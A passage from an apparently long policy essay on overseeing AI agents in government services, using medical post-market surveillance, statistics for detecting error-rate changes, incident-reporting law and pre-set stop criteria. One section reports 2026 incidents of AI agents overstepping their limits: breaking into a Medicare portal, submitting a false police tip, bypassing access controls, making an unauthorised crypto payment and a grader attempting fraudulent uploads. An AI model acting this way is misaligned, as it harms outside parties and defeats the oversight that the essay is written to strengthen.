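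The case for going ahead is that patients are waiting now. Skin Analytics expects DERM to free 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year in the region, but that estimate comes from modelling, and the time saved is one of the things REAL-DERM is supposed to measure. The company also reports that DERM is right 99.5 per cent of the time when it rules out cancer, but a program that cleared everybody would be right about 94 per cent of the time. As more trusts adopt DERM, researchers will have fewer hospitals without it to use as a comparison.

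A department using an agent has less time to gather evidence than a hospital using DERM, because DERM's algorithm is fixed and the agent's model may be replaced within months. Three years would be far too long for the agent's approval, which should probably last a year at most. The first results should be due after three or four months, and the study would have to start on the same day as the agent. If the auditors, the comparison group and the data agreements are not ready by then, the department should delay the launch.

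## Surveillance after approval, and withdrawal

A year of conditional use can reveal an agent's common mistakes, but it may miss rare ones, and the results won't cover later versions. Similarly, a medical trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence on harm and performance after a product is in use, a practice called post-market surveillance.

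### How medicine finds harm after approval

The simplest method is to ask people to report suspected harm. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Doctors use the scheme to report suspected side effects, and patients now can too. They need only suspect that a drug caused harm, so a report doesn't prove that it did.

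Manufacturers have stricter duties. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American rules. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, but only five if it must act quickly to prevent a serious danger to public health. The duty covers mistakes by users as well as faults in the device.

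A registry follows everyone who receives a product, including people who have no problems with it, so analysts can calculate a failure rate. Hip replacement registries showed that about one in eight metal hips of one type needed replacing within five years, and the manufacturer recalled that type in 2010.

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate a rate of harm from voluntary reports. Instead, they look for drugs where an unusually large share of the reports concern one kind of harm. Suppose a regulator of AI agents had received these complaints.

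| | Wrongful refusals | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits agent | $a = 30$ | $b = 70$ |
| All other agents | $c = 100$ | $d = 900$ |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a complaint concerns a wrongful refusal in the two rows:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} \approx 3.9$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right)$$

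which here runs from 2.4 to 6.2. Analysts commonly treat a lower limit above 1 as a reason to investigate. It can't prove harm, because the ratio measures what people complain about. An agent that decides benefits will naturally attract more complaints about refusals than one that repairs software, so the regulator should compare it with other benefits agents. But if those agents all run on the same model and share its fault, the ratio will stay close to 1 and the fault will remain hidden.

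### What the reports miss

Most side effects never reach the regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94 per cent. Even very serious reactions go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, and the national reporting programme received 4 per cent of them, about 27. One Australian centre reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions, so reporting rates evidently vary a lot from place to place.

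The share also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's newness among the possible causes, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. If reports about a drug double, the drug may be doing more harm, or media coverage may have led more people to report reactions.

The American database of device reports shares these weaknesses and has others. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98 per cent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood glucose. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are poor. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

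Many of the reports are also nearly useless for finding a cause. None gave the location of the event, 73 per cent lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 per cent had no date. The forms classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, which doesn't suit software that works as designed but does worse on patients unlike those in its training data. Both reports classified as deaths described the death as unrelated to the device. For an agent, the most damaging gap would be a missing version number, because nobody could tell which system had made the mistake.

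Recalls often come without any visible warning in these data. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. For 22 of the 43, the study found no matching report in the American database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. It may have missed some matches because it searched by device and manufacturer name. Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern, with recalls for 5.8 per cent of devices and reported adverse events for only 5.2 per cent.

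The typical recall came 458 days after approval, and a general agent might have been through several versions by then. The most common reported problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used the device as its maker expected. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of devices with one, but the difference was much less certain once they adjusted for other characteristics.

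### How long it takes to notice a change

A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Even a complete record with no serious errors leaves some doubt. The $3/n$ rule used earlier for accident-free years also gives an upper limit on the serious error rate, at 95 per cent confidence. After 250 cases, the number of renewals that doctors may have to review in Utah's prescription pilot, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. After 1,000 cases, it is about 0.3 per cent. An agent that handled 10,000 cases a day could still make up to 120 serious errors a day at the first limit, or 30 at the second.

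Suppose a national benefits agent handles 10,000 cases a day and makes one serious error a day. An update then doubles the rate. Over $T$ days, the government should expect about $T$ errors if nothing has changed and $2T$ if the rate has doubled, with standard deviations of $\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{2T}$. For a one-sided 5 per cent test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the normal approximation gives

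$$2T - T = 1.645\sqrt{T} + 0.84\sqrt{2T}$$

so $T$ is about 8 days. (An exact calculation gives nine or ten.) That assumes somebody records every error. If people report only one in twenty, the government needs twenty times as long to see the same number, or about 160 days. The agent will have made 160 extra serious errors by then, and its developer may already have replaced the faulty version.

The 160-day figure also holds only if the share of errors that get reported stays constant. If publicity raised that share from one in twenty to one in ten, reports would double with no change in the agent. The government could guard against this by running the old and new versions side by side, since publicity would affect reports about both. With half the cases going to each version, the comparison would take about 36 days even if every error were recorded, because the government would have to estimate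 both error rates instead of relying on a known rate for the old version.

One department can't reliably monitor an agent's serious errors alone. At about one serious error per 10,000 claims, a department that handles 100,000 claims a year would have about ten. It would need about ten months to detect a doubling of that rate if every error were reported, and about 16 years if only one in twenty were. Departments that use the same version of an agent should therefore pool their reports.

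Audits are more reliable than complaints because the auditors know what share of cases they have checked. But rechecking a random 500 of the 10,000 daily cases would find only one in twenty of the serious errors, so it would take the same 160 days to reveal the doubling. At 40 minutes a case, it would also occupy about 45 people. The auditors should check the cases where serious errors are most likely. If nearly all serious errors are wrongful refusals, and the agent proposes 1,000 refusals a day, rechecking 500 of those would find about half the errors and reveal the doubling in about 16 days.

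All these figures are for a single test on a date fixed beforehand. For continuous monitoring, hospitals and factories use a running total called a CUSUM. If $x_t$ is the number of serious errors on day $t$, the total for detecting a rise from one a day to two is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 1.44)$$

At one error a day, the total keeps falling back towards zero. At two errors a day, it rises by about 0.56 a day on average until it passes a limit and somebody investigates. A lower limit reveals a bad update sooner but causes more false alarms.

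### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

An agent's software can log every case, every tool the agent used and the version that was running, while a doctor's report depends on the doctor's memory and spare time. The department also knows how many claims the agent handled, so it can calculate error rates directly. If an update goes wrong, the department may be able to restore the previous version within minutes, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation.

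Hyperscribe, the agent that writes clinical notes, shows how useful logs can be. In tests, 6.6 per cent of attempts to write a note hit an error, but automatic retries fixed nearly all of them and users would have noticed little. In live use, one clinician complained that a note had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Shah and colleagues traced such mix-ups to a vague instruction about who was speaking, and the team rewrote it.

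But the log would presumably have recorded that note as a success. A clinician caught the mistake by reading the note and knowing what the patient had said. A claimant who receives a confidently worded letter of refusal may believe it and never complain, and an officer who trusts the agent may not look any further. To estimate how many errors the department is missing, auditors could plant known mistakes among the live drafts and count how many the officers and the monitoring software catch. If they caught 60 of 100, detecting the doubled error rate would take about 13 days instead of 8. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so 13 days is probably optimistic.

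Surveillance in medicine also relies on differences between places. A hospital with an unusually high death rate stands out, and investigators can look for a careless surgeon or a contaminated ward. If every benefits office receives the same faulty update to its AI agent at once, no office will stand out, and investigators can detect the fault only by comparing results with earlier ones or with those of an office that has kept the old version.

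Instant rollback doesn't correct letters that have already gone out, and it may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model. The contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available for a few months after each update, and the department should be able to find every claim that the faulty version handled.

### How incidents came to light in 2026

The department's records won't show harm to people outside the office. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long such harm can go unnoticed.

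In June an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves non-public data |
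| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after searching billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told |

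OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and about another month to tell the agency. The government then took nine days to inform its senior officials. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it.

The police in Philadelphia waited almost as long. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The form did little damage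 because a spam filter caught it before anyone had noticed what the model was doing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases of this sort, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal and has notified the government agencies involved.

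By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered the case in September, so the evidence had been available for more than two months before anyone acted on it.

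A complete log is therefore of little use unless somebody searches it properly. Anthropic's first search missed a security-test incident from January, which the company found only in August. Automated reviewers help with the volume of logs but also make mistakes. When an OpenAI model bypassed access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data, the model grading its work did not consistently flag this. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, according to Forlini.

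Outsiders sometimes found incidents before the developer disclosed them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had previously received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. It promised a framework for reporting such incidents and published the first six reports under it on 17 September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

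These cases are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm in offices. The Medicare breach and the false tip both happened during developers' own training or testing, and nobody has published the number of comparable runs. OpenAI's 19 cases also do not show that its agents are worse than a rival's, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will report more cases. Penalising OpenAI for that would be a mistake, since other developers would learn to search less.

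### Reporting duties in the EU, the UK and California

OpenAI published its 19 cases under a framework it wrote itself. The law requires some reports, but mostly of more serious harm.

| Place | Who must report what | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models: serious incidents | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under a voluntary code | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
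| EU | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 15 days; ten for a death; two for the widest or most disruptive incidents | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws |
| Great Britain | Makers of medical devices, including AI: serious incidents | 15 days; ten for a death; two for a serious public health threat | Since 16 June 2025 |
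| UK | Organisations that control personal data: breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours | Since 2018 |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |

The UK has no general duty to report incidents involving AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would require operators of essential services and large IT suppliers to give a first notice within 24 hours of a serious cyber incident. It would not cover AI developers unless they belong to one of those groups. Australia plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

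California's definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary of these incidents each year. The Medicare breach and the false murder tip seem to fall outside the definition, and a thousand miscalculated housing awards would too. The EU's definition is wider because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent wrongly refused claimants of one nationality, the refusals might therefore qualify as an incident once the high-risk rules apply.

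Most of these deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, so a developer could benefit from not looking for incidents. A 15-day limit would have brought OpenAI's email to Services Australia forward by about two weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

A department can close some of these gaps by contract. It could require the developer to search its logs at least once a week and to report within a few days any unauthorised action by the same model, including actions that affected other customers or happened in testing. The department, in turn, would have to give the developer a contact address that staff check at weekends.

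### Deciding in advance when to stop

Surveillance protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Hill and colleagues want conditional recommendations to include explicit stop criteria. Writing them before launch matters because supporters of an agent already in use can always find a reason to wait for another month of data. The benefits agent might have these criteria.

| What happens | What the department does |
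|---|---|
| The agent takes any action outside its permissions | Suspends it in every centre the same day |
| The running total of serious errors passes its limit | Returns to the previous version and rechecks claims decided since the update |
| The agent does clearly worse than officers for a named group | Sends that group's claims to officers without the agent |
| The audit results are more than two weeks late | Gives the agent no new claims until they arrive |
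| A cheaper system does as well for two quarters running | Asks the committee to reconsider at the next renewal |

Returning to an earlier version should require much less evidence than withdrawing the agent altogether. Suppose the national agent saves £3 a claim, or £30,000 a day, and each wrongful refusal costs £2,500, as in the earlier cost–benefit example. One extra wrongful refusal a day would cost far less than the agent saves, so it would not justify withdrawal. But if the previous version is still available and costs the same to run, going back to it avoids the £2,500 loss at almost no expense. The government can therefore tolerate more false alarms. If it accepts a one-in-five chance of a false alarm instead of one in twenty, it can detect the doubled error rate in about four days instead of eight.

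That reasoning is about money and average harm, so it should not apply when an agent exceeds its permissions. A single breach may show that the limits on the worst loss have failed, and the department can't estimate how large the next loss would be.

### Why health systems seldom remove what they have adopted

Many technologies become poor value for money without any alarming event. NICE's "existing use" guidance, formerly called late-stage assessment, helps the NHS decide whether established products in widespread use are value for money. These assessments tend to compare rival products of one type to judge whether the more expensive ones are worth their higher price. This would suit agents well, because an agent that was the best buy last year may now cost several times as much as an equally good one. However, such comparisons mostly move buyers from one product to another, and can easily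 leave out the option of using none of them.

Stopping a practice altogether is harder. In 2019 NHS England told hospitals to stop routinely offering four procedures, including surgery for snoring, and to restrict 13 others. A later comparison with other procedures found little sign that the programme had sped up the fall in their use. Even a regulator's decision may not end a practice. In 2011 the FDA withdrew approval of the drug Avastin for breast cancer after further trials failed to show that it helped patients live longer, but US Medicare kept paying for that use.

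There are several likely reasons. People who would lose a treatment know it and may campaign to keep it, while those who would benefit from spending the money elsewhere usually don't know that they would. Doctors have spent years learning the procedure, and the manufacturer will defend its sales. Stopping may also save less than expected if the staff and equipment remain. Health systems often demand stronger evidence to stop a practice than they had for starting it, partly because stopping looks like an admission that patients received poor care.

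Some of these obstacles to withdrawal would be weaker for agents. Few claimants would campaign to keep a particular agent, and a department can test going back to human officers in one centre without putting anybody's health at risk. But officers may be as attached to an agent as surgeons are to an operation, and the manager who bought it will have a reputation to protect.

Unlike a drug company, an agent's developer can also answer every bad result by releasing a new version and pointing out that the evidence concerns the old one. This will often be true, and the new version may well be better. But if the department keeps using the agent while it waits for fresh evidence, and the developer updates it again before that evidence arrives, no result will ever count against the version in use. The department can avoid this by suspending a version that fails and letting its replacement handle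 live claims only after it has passed the same tests.
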